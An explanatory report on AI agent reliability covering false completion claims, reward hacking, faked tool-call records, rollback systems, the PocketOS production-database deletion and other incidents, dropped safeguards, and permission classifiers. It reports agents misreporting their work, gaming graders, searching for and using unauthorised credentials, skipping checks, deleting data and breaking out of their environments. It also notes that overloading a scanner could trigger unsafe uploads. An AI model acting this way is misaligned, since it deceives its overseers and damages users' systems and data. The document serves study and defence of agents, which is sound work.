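| Tian and colleagues | Some are | Sometimes | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% correct for the best model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Half are | For half of them | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 31% |
| Chen and colleagues | Six of nine types are | Yes, unless the tool is blocked | GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.5 | Losses of up to 47 points |

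The automatic retries in the Princeton test make the biggest difference, because only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures. On a task of ten calls, about 81% of runs would contain no failure (0.979^10 ≈ 0.81). Even an agent that never recovered from a failure would keep about 81% of its normal accuracy, so the test could hardly have shown a large drop in accuracy. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, by contrast, nearly every run contained a fault in a call that the agent actually made.

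Differences between models explain part of the conflict. Many of the small open-weight models that Woo and colleagues tested rarely retried after a temporary error, which is the simplest form of recovery. But these differences can't explain all of it, because results for GPT-5.5 also conflict. Faults barely affected it in the Princeton study, yet with a standard prompt it lost more than half of its success rate on ToolMaze.

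The results are therefore consistent. A harness that automatically retries failed calls can remove most brief, visible faults before the model sees them, as long as those calls are safe to repeat. Retrying doesn't fix lasting faults or catch invalid data that looks valid. All five studies introduced faults deliberately, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs in everyday use.

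None of the five studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or any newer model as an agent. Newer models may well notice bad data more often, but Zhu and colleagues found signs that this ability improves slowly. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in tasks completed with working tools, but only 4.9 points in recovery from failures. Six models from several developers are weak evidence of a trend, and models also improve in ways other than size.

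## How can an agent's own mistakes be found and undone?

Agents make mistakes even when every tool works. In the sales-chart example, the agent overwrote last quarter's chart by saving the new one under the same name. Repairing a mistake like that requires someone to notice it and a way to restore the earlier state.

Checks differ in how much they depend on the agent that did the work:

| Check | Evidence it adds | What it could miss in the chart example |
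|---|---|---|
| The agent states that it is done | None | Any mistake |
| The agent rereads its work | None, unless it looks something up again | Month-end exchange rates used as monthly averages |
| Software runs tests | Whether the result meets fixed conditions | Anything the tests don't cover |
| The agent or other software reads back what changed | The actual file or database record | Damage to files that nobody thought to look at |
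| A second model reviews the work | Another reader, sometimes with its own tools | Wrong figures, if it reads only the final message |
| A person reviews the work | Knowledge of what the user wanted | Small errors in a long piece of work |

The agent in the example opened the finished image and saw ten bars. That check could have revealed a missing month, but not the loss of the old chart.

### False reports of completion

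*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how far users can trust an agent's final message. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. All the tools worked, and the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

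Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs: false claim | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
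| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was unfinished.

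When the researchers required agents to use subagents, coverage improved. But for each of the six models in this experiment, at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete didn't disclose the gap.

The five scenarios demanded unusual thoroughness, and the researchers designed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to everyday requests. Newer models still make false reports. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work that the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it also judged the papers.

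Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, though they didn't test this. If graders reward a convincing summary, an honest report of partial work may score lower than a false report of complete work. OpenAI had already tried to correct an earlier model's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

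Users may get fewer false reports of success when they can check the result themselves. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 1,730 failed customer-service runs from eight model families. The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could verify the result. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, so Advani calls for tests in more settings where the user can verify the result.

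### Why rereading finds little

An agent that rereads its work usually has the same information and assumptions as before. If it mistook month-end rates for monthly averages, rereading its work will not correct the mistake.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues had models review their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy often fell because the models replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their software used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

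Today's models reason far better than earlier ones, but they still judge their own work poorly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

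An earlier round of the study shows how a mistake can survive into a polished report. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. To catch the mistake, the agent needed to find out why the answers were missing. Rereading the report for consistency would not have helped, because the answers really were missing.

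### Passing a test without doing the task

Tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. For example, the monitor that caught some invented answers worked much better once it used ordinary code. But an agent can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking. A blank image, for instance, would pass a test that checks only that `chart.png` exists.

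The security startup Gray Swan measured how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and models from several other companies, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of at least 10%. Gray Swan warns that even a low rate adds up, because agents have the opportunity many times a day.

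An agent that rarely cheats may still not pursue what its user wants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where that differs from what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is compatible with Gray Swan's result, since an agent can please a grader without breaking any rule.

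Some agents have tampered with the records of their own actions. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 contained clear signs of faked tool calls. A record is therefore good evidence only if the harness keeps it where the agent can't edit it.

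A check of the final state has a different weakness, because it doesn't cover the steps the agent took to reach that state. An agent may issue the correct refund without checking whether the rules allowed it, and the run would still pass. Advani cites a study of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in which 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes involved procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check.

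### Checks that worked on research software

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a 2026 field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology. Researchers set the goals and chose the tests, while agents such as Codex and Claude Code wrote the code. Three of the projects show what different tests can catch:

- **Comparison with the original.** Agents rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where fragments of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The team ran both versions on 10,000 short sequences from yeast. They agreed on 99.815% of single sequences and 99.883% of paired ones. This test finds differences between the versions, but not errors that they share.
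- **Data set aside for checking.** Before asking GPT-5.5 to speed up the genome-assembly program hifiasm, the researcher prepared separate datasets for development and for checking. A change that helped only with the development data would therefore have shown up. The agent cut the running time on real human data by nearly 15%.
- **Synthetic data with known answers.** A rewrite of the statistics package bayesm ran 2 to 20 times as fast as the original. But in one method the agent had turned a control setting upside down, so that an intended value of 4 would have become ¼. A separate bug in the calculation got through the earlier comparisons, and researchers found it only by running the program on thousands of artificial datasets with known results.

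Another method in the bayesm rewrite had a wrongly scaled correction factor but still gave plausible results overall. Philip Ewels, who led a project that combined 15 quality-control tools, calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong". Ewels built an independent set of tests and never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work.

Agents could not reliably judge whether the work was scientifically correct, so the projects still needed experts. The field report relies on accounts from people involved in completed projects, so we can't tell from it how often this kind of work goes wrong. The Decoder mentions a METR study of ordinary software in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified.

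### A second model or a person

A second model adds little as a checker if it sees only what the first one wrote. Advani tested whether five models, each given five different prompts, could tell false claims of success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple program trained on word patterns in labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks and is far cheaper to run, but somebody first has to label enough runs to train it.

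Reviewers find more mistakes when they can run or open the work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 AI agents doing research, in which running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D design, which a reviewer could catch only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

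In that freelance test, a second agent criticised each result like a demanding client, and the first agent then revised it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the people who made the final judgment rated Claude Fable 5's work as at least equal to a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. That was the highest rate the test had recorded, but the critic had plainly let through much work that a client would reject. People are still the best judges of whether a result is what the client wanted, but their time is expensive, so it makes sense for software to do every check it can first.

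### Five ways to undo or contain a mistake

**Version control** keeps earlier versions of files. With Git, the most widely used system, the user can save the folder before the agent starts and restore a file afterwards:

```
git add -A && git commit -m "Before the agent starts"
git restore chart.png
```

This would have saved last quarter's chart. It works only for files that the user has told Git to keep, and an agent with full access to the folder could delete Git's history too.

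**A snapshot** records a whole disk or virtual machine at one moment. On the ZFS file system, the commands look like this:

```
zfs snapshot work/sales@before
zfs rollback work/sales@before
```

A snapshot also covers files that nobody thought to save. But rolling back to it erases every later change, including good work by the user or another agent.

**A transaction** groups changes to a database so that they all take effect or none do. Suppose an agent means to refund one order but selects all of a customer's orders:

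```
BEGIN; UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE customer = 4127;
ROLLBACK;
```

If the harness counts the changed rows before making the change permanent, it can still cancel the whole change. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole run, whose effects become final only if it meets the task's conditions. How well this protects the user depends on how reliably those conditions are checked. If the check is the agent's own report, false claims of success will get through.

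**A compensating action** makes up for an earlier action that the system can't simply erase:

```
Action:        book a hotel room for May 12–14
Compensation:  cancel the booking and pay any cancellation fee
```

For a task of many steps, the harness can store a compensating action for each step, such as cancelling a hotel booking, and run these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. Database researchers described this method, the saga pattern, in 1987. Undoing a step may depend on another party, and the hotel may refuse to cancel.

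**Idempotency**, which makes a retry safe, prevents duplicates rather than undoing them. The sender attaches the same key to both attempts:

```
Pay €200, key invoice-881  →  paid
Pay €200, key invoice-881  →  already paid, no new charge
```

### Rollback built for agents

GoEX, a 2024 system for running actions that a language model proposes, was designed to let people check actions after they happen instead of before. It provides an undo function where possible and limits the potential damage when an action can't be undone.

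Later systems automate more of the decision. STRATUS, from 2025, uses agents to repair faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), it saves the state before each limited group of actions and keeps a stack of the agents' actions. It also measures how severe the fault is and uses that measure to decide whether to keep the changes or have an undo agent reverse them. SagaLLM, also from 2025, has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the work. *POLAR* objects that people can examine the rollback path in such systems only after the agent has acted, when it may be too late to learn that the path doesn't work.

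Restoring only the files can leave an agent with a record that no longer matches them. If the harness restores the old `chart.png` but the record still shows that the agent saved a new chart, the agent may continue as though the new one existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's record and its environment to the same moment. It also keeps information from the failed attempt, since an agent with no memory of its mistake could easily repeat it.

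Restoring an agent to an earlier point can create new errors outside the machine. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this can lead to a double payment. The agent pays a bill, and the harness then restores a state from before the payment. The model has no record of the payment, so it writes a new request with a new reference number, which the bank accepts as a separate payment. Idempotency keys don't help if the model generates a new one each time. The harness should derive the key from a fixed value, such as the invoice number, and keep its list of completed payments outside the state it restores.

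According to Google's documentation for its agent toolkit, rewinding can't undo effects on outside services. *ACRFence* also cites an industry study that found no built-in protection against duplicate actions in that toolkit or in two other popular ones, LangGraph and CrewAI. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) offers a method, with computer-checked proofs, for working out which earlier requests and approvals a restored agent must account for, but it needs a complete record of what the agent did.

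Rollback is still rare in research on agents that keep information over long periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found some form of it in only 27. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's stored facts or back out of a half-finished task, and even fewer undo effects on the outside world. The survey also points out that the harness must record, at the time the agent acts, what a rollback will need. Without a copy of the old chart or a list of the messages the agent sent, nobody can reconstruct them later just by asking the agent.

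### What no rollback restores

Some effects remain even if the harness restores every file on the machine:

- **Disclosed secrets.** The owner can replace a leaked password, but someone may already have used it. Nobody can make a published medical record private again.
- **Sent messages.** A correction is a second message, and the recipient may have acted on the first.
- **Completed payments.** A refund is a new payment that usually needs the recipient's cooperation. If the recipient is a fraudster, the money may be gone.
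- **Data whose backups went too.** If the agent's credentials also give access to the backups, one bad command can erase both. A useful backup sits where the agent can't delete it, and someone has tested that it can be restored.

These actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether a later action can make up for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for any that can't be made up for. The harness can then let an agent edit files under version control, and review the edits afterwards, but stop the agent before it sends the edited files to a customer.

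Sorting actions by how easily they can be undone means considering the circumstances as well as the tool. Saving `chart.png` is easy to undo in a folder under version control, but the change is permanent if it overwrites the only copy.

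## When do agents do more than they were asked?

An agent that can't finish a task in the expected way may do something the user wouldn't have allowed, such as uploading a company's sales figures to a charting website because the plotting package is missing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The table applies them to the sales-chart example.

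| Cause | What goes wrong | In the sales-chart example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess initiative | The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve | It uploads the sales figures to a charting website |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what an action will affect | It saves `chart.png` without knowing that this replaces last quarter's chart |
| Planted instructions | Text in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent | A page of exchange rates contains an order to email the sales file to a stranger |
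| A goal of the model's own | The agent pursues something its user doesn't want | It alters the figures for a purpose of its own |

Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the fourth cause in practice, though it checks for it in every model it releases. Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns the first two causes.

The company keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Three of the examples it has adapted from that log show how ordinary the starting point can be:

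- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same software. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
- An agent got a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other credentials that might work.
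- A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to somebody else.

The search for credentials is clearly excess initiative, while the guessed job name is closer to an honest mistake. The deleted branches involve some of both, because the agent misread a vague request and then took drastic action. Better information would help with the mistakes. For example, the agent would not need to guess if the harness told it which jobs belonged to the user. But better information may not stop an agent from using a credential meant for another task, because the agent may already know what the credential is for.

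In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent tried to release new software, the release failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Like the search for credentials, this is hard to distinguish from good error recovery, because the agent noticed the failure, found the cause and tried another route. To address this, Anthropic instructs its permission classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks proposed actions, to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

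### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of the cloud provider Railway, gives Railway's version and agrees with Crane's on the main steps.

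| Step | What happened | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch | Stopping to ask the user |
| 2 | It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway | Checking what the volume contained |
| 3 | It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file | Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it |
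| 4 | It used the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, to request the deletion | A token that could only manage web addresses |
| 5 | Railway deleted the volume at once | The 48-hour delay that already applied to deletions from Railway's website |
| 6 | The volume's backups disappeared with it | Backups in a separate place that PocketOS could reach |

The deletion took a single request and, according to Crane, nine seconds.

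When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. If that is true, the agent made an honest mistake about what the volume held. It also took too much initiative by looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

The explanation is weak evidence, though. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, warns that an agent can give an articulate explanation that has no connection to what caused its actions, and recommends relying on the session log instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but the warning is sound. Frank Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, also considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies on the model's self-diagnosis. The agent's actions are much better established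 than the reasons for them, since Railway confirms the token, the request and the deletion.

#### How much data did PocketOS get back?

Early reports described the data loss as permanent. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported a partial restore with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote while the company was running on a three-month-old backup.

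Railway recovered the data within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 post announcing this and describes the recovery as apparently complete. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Crane and Railway both confirmed the recovery. It took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in contact with Crane. Abdelwahab also says that the customer has all its data back.

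PocketOS recovered its data, but only after the loss had disrupted its customers' work. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The recovery depended on copies that Railway keeps off-site for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. But a customer would have had little reason to expect such a recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13. A Railway employee replies that deletions requested through the API are immediate and permanent.

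#### Who was to blame?

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had put explicit safety rules for the project in the agent's instructions, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice, and that the systems the agent calls have to enforce the rules. He faults Railway for deleting production data without confirmation, for keeping backups in the same volume as the data, and for issuing a token with far more power than its purpose suggested.

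Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a fully permissioned token on an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the levels of access obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested through the API.

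The two sides also disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane says every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, while Abdelwahab says customers could restrict one to a single workspace or project. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, tested this and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. A token for changing web addresses in production could therefore still delete production volumes. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but probably not this database.

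Others blame the founder. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, asks why companies find it so hard to keep a person involved, and finds some truth in a viral comment that the disaster was entirely Crane's fault. A commenter quoted by ServiceNow says an agent should have no access to production keys. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, but it still left a working credential in a file that the agent could read.

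Cursor and Anthropic had not responded publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Their part in the incident matters because the agent could have avoided it by asking about the credential mismatch. The failure of Railway, the provider, isn't the only one, but it is the easiest to fix, because Railway could delay deletions for all its customers with one change, while nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will ask.

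### What incidents can't show

The PocketOS case resembles one from July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. That explanation deserves the same caution as the one in the PocketOS case.

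Such reports have continued even as models have improved. In September 2026, a developer asked Anthropic's Claude Code to test some repairs on copies of files and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test area contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location. During a cleanup, the agent followed the junctions to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them. It also destroyed the stored history that Git needed to restore them. This looks like an honest mistake about which files the command would reach. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the story comes from a Reddit post that its author later deleted.

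In October, Tom's Hardware described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished TV season (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents went far outside their assigned environment and broke into Hugging Face.

These cases prove that such failures happen, but not how often, because nobody knows in how many runs nothing went wrong. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while a deletion that the user refused, or undid from a backup, probably never becomes public. Reports can also be exaggerated or leave out what the user did.

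People are using agents far more, so the number of reports could grow even if each run became safer. An increase therefore wouldn't show that agents are becoming more reckless.

Company records are more systematic but still incomplete. Anthropic collected 52 real examples of agents doing more than they were asked, to test its permission classifier. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The examples help in studying what agents do, but readers can't calculate how often it happens without the total number of sessions, and the collection can't include actions that nobody noticed.

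### When the safeguard itself fails

Controlled experiments can count both the safe and the unsafe runs. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a protective step stops working. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, and the scanner breaks. The agent could try again, use another scanner or stop. It could also complete the task by uploading the report unscanned.

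The researchers built 12 tasks, four in each of three areas, and each required a safeguard:

- Before changing a file, the agent had to keep a copy of the original.
- Before uploading a file, it had to scan the contents and confirm that it had authorisation.
- Before querying a database, it had to check which data it was allowed to read.

Seven models attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers planted no fault in the first condition, made random tool calls fail in the second, and made the protective step fail in the third. They judged each run from the actual files, uploads and database queries, so an agent's claim that it had made a backup did not count as evidence.

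| Condition | Runs that ended normally | All runs without the required protection | Runs that dropped the protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random fault | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% (9 runs) |
| Fault in the protective step | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% (41 runs) |

The gap between 41 runs and 9 is partly due to random faults often hitting some other step, which gave the agent no reason to drop the safeguard. The larger problem is that about a third of the runs in every condition lacked the safeguard even when the runs in the last column are left out. Many agents therefore neglected it without a fault prompting them to.

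The models responded differently when the protective step was faulty. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a failure, but only because it usually ignored the safeguard from the start (in 25 of 36 runs). DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs. Qwen Plus's share of unprotected runs was 58 percentage points higher with faults than without them.

Of the 50 runs that dropped a protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task, so someone checking only the finished work would count those 39 as successes.

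#### Clear error messages did not help

Error messages help agents recover from ordinary faults. In a further 1,296 runs with four of the models, Ma and colleagues tested whether clearer messages would also keep agents from dropping safeguards. Agents dropped the protection in 30% of runs when the software reported a failure, 31% when it reported an incomplete result and 34% when it reported an unknown result.

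In some runs, the agent could use a tool to verify digitally signed evidence about whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent continued even after the tool correctly reported that the protection was not in place. Better fault detection would not have solved this problem, because the agents already had the information they needed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection more often when the protective step could fail more times. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the step failed up to once, 16 when it failed up to twice and 20 when it failed up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping the protection in 13, 10 and 11 runs. A harness that keeps retrying a broken scanner may therefore make unsafe behaviour more likely with some models but not others.

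Ma and colleagues suggest that attackers might exploit this weakness. Someone who can overload a scanning service, for instance by using up a quota that several programs share, might not need to plant any instructions to get an agent to upload unscanned files. The experiment shows what agents do after such a failure, but not how easy the failure would be to cause in a real company.

The figures can't be generalized to all current agents. The tests included GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 but no Claude model and none of OpenAI's newer models, and every task deliberately put a safeguard in the agent's path. Still, DeepSeek V4 Pro is a 2026 model, so the problem is not limited to old ones.

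### Choosing a tool with too much power

An agent can also exceed its task by choosing a more powerful tool than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for studying this behavior. According to Ma and colleagues, it includes cases in which an agent moves to a more powerful tool after a failure. For example, an agent that can't open a customer record with a read-only tool might switch to an administrator's tool that can also delete the record. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it encountered a credential mismatch and used a token that covered the whole account.

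Using weaker tools limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent follows the required precautions. For example, an agent can send out an unscanned report with an ordinary upload tool, while an administrator's tool can be safe if the agent has permission to use it and a backup exists. A system therefore needs to check both how powerful a tool is and whether the conditions for using it are met.

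### Attaching the safeguard to the effect

A safeguard that exists only as a step in the agent's plan can disappear when the agent changes the plan. Ma and colleagues propose a framework called ARGUS, which attaches the safeguard to the effect instead. The rule is no longer "run the scanner, then upload" but "no file leaves unless a valid scan of its current contents exists". The agent can change its route as often as it likes, and the rule still applies. ARGUS works in four steps:

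1. The people who run the system write down what must be true before each sensitive effect, such as an upload, a change to a file or a database query.
2. The software keeps evidence that these conditions hold and ties it to the exact file and destination. If the file changes after the scan, the scan no longer counts. If the scanner fails, an existing authorisation remains valid, but the scan is still missing.
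3. The agent can submit a new plan, which the software tests without touching the real data. Copying a file and then editing it passes. Editing it first and then copying it fails, even though both plans use the same tools and produce a backup.
4. Immediately before each real effect, the software checks the conditions again, whichever tool the agent has chosen.

The last check matters because permission can change after the plan passes. In 112 scripted cases, somebody had withdrawn or altered the permission, or the software could no longer confirm it. A version that relied on the earlier permission allowed every action, while one that checked again blocked them all.

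#### The 864-run test

Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS with four models on the same 12 tasks, with and without faults. They compared agents without enforcement, agents that ARGUS only blocked, and agents that were also told how to meet the missing condition. Each combination ran three times, for a total of 864 runs. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the 288 runs without enforcement.

A gate that correctly blocks every unprotected action must score zero on this measure, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. It would be more useful to know whether agents could still finish their tasks.

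Blocking alone often left the work undone. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking, and finished 21 of 33 safely when it also received advice. With advice added, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed little help because it finished nearly every task with blocking alone. Without enforcement, it completed all 36 tasks but kept the protection intact in only 19.

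The advice seems to have helped more than testing new plans did. Across the experiment, ARGUS approved only 23 such plans, and agents carried out 21 of them. All three setups had the tools needed for a safe alternative, so many agents could reach a safe result once the software blocked the unsafe route and reported what was missing.

ARGUS also depends on people writing the right conditions in advance. If nobody has specified that a file needs scanning, the software will let it through unscanned.

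The software also can't protect against actions that bypass it. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway from the command line, so a gate that covered only the harness's other tools would have missed it. Blocking the deletion by every route would have required Railway itself to refuse to delete the volume until an independent backup existed.

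## Who should approve an agent's actions, a person or a classifier?

A gate such as ARGUS enforces only conditions written in advance. For everything else, a person or a program has to judge each action when the agent proposes it. Coding agents used to leave most of these judgments to the user through approval prompts. Since spring 2026, users of Claude Code and Codex have been able to let a second model decide instead.

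### Five ways to approve an action

Suppose the agent in the sales-chart example can't find a plotting package and tries to upload the company's figures to a charting website. The approval mode determines what happens next.

| Mode | Who decides | What happens to the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The user, for each action | The user gets a prompt and can refuse |
| List of allowed commands | The user, in advance, for each kind of command | It runs without a prompt if the list covers it, for example by allowing any Python program |
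| Approval of a plan | The user, once, before the work starts | The plan doesn't mention it, because the problem came up later |
| Permission classifier | A second model, for each action | The model should block it, because the user never asked to send the figures anywhere |
| No checks | The agent | It runs |

Products combine these modes. Claude Code users can add their own rules to any mode. A rule that forbids something applies even when the other checks are off, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that a Codex user can approve an action once or that type of action for the session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other options, such as changing an action's arguments before approving it or attaching comments to a plan.

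Anthropic's classifier mode, called auto mode, became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or switch off the checks, which protects users who download a project from a stranger.

### How carefully do people read approval prompts?

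Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have switched them off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about command-line actions.

Users' own rules can also allow more than they seem to. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or contact a server.

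The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people click without reading, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap in approval rates between prompts and plans may reflect preference as well as attention.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

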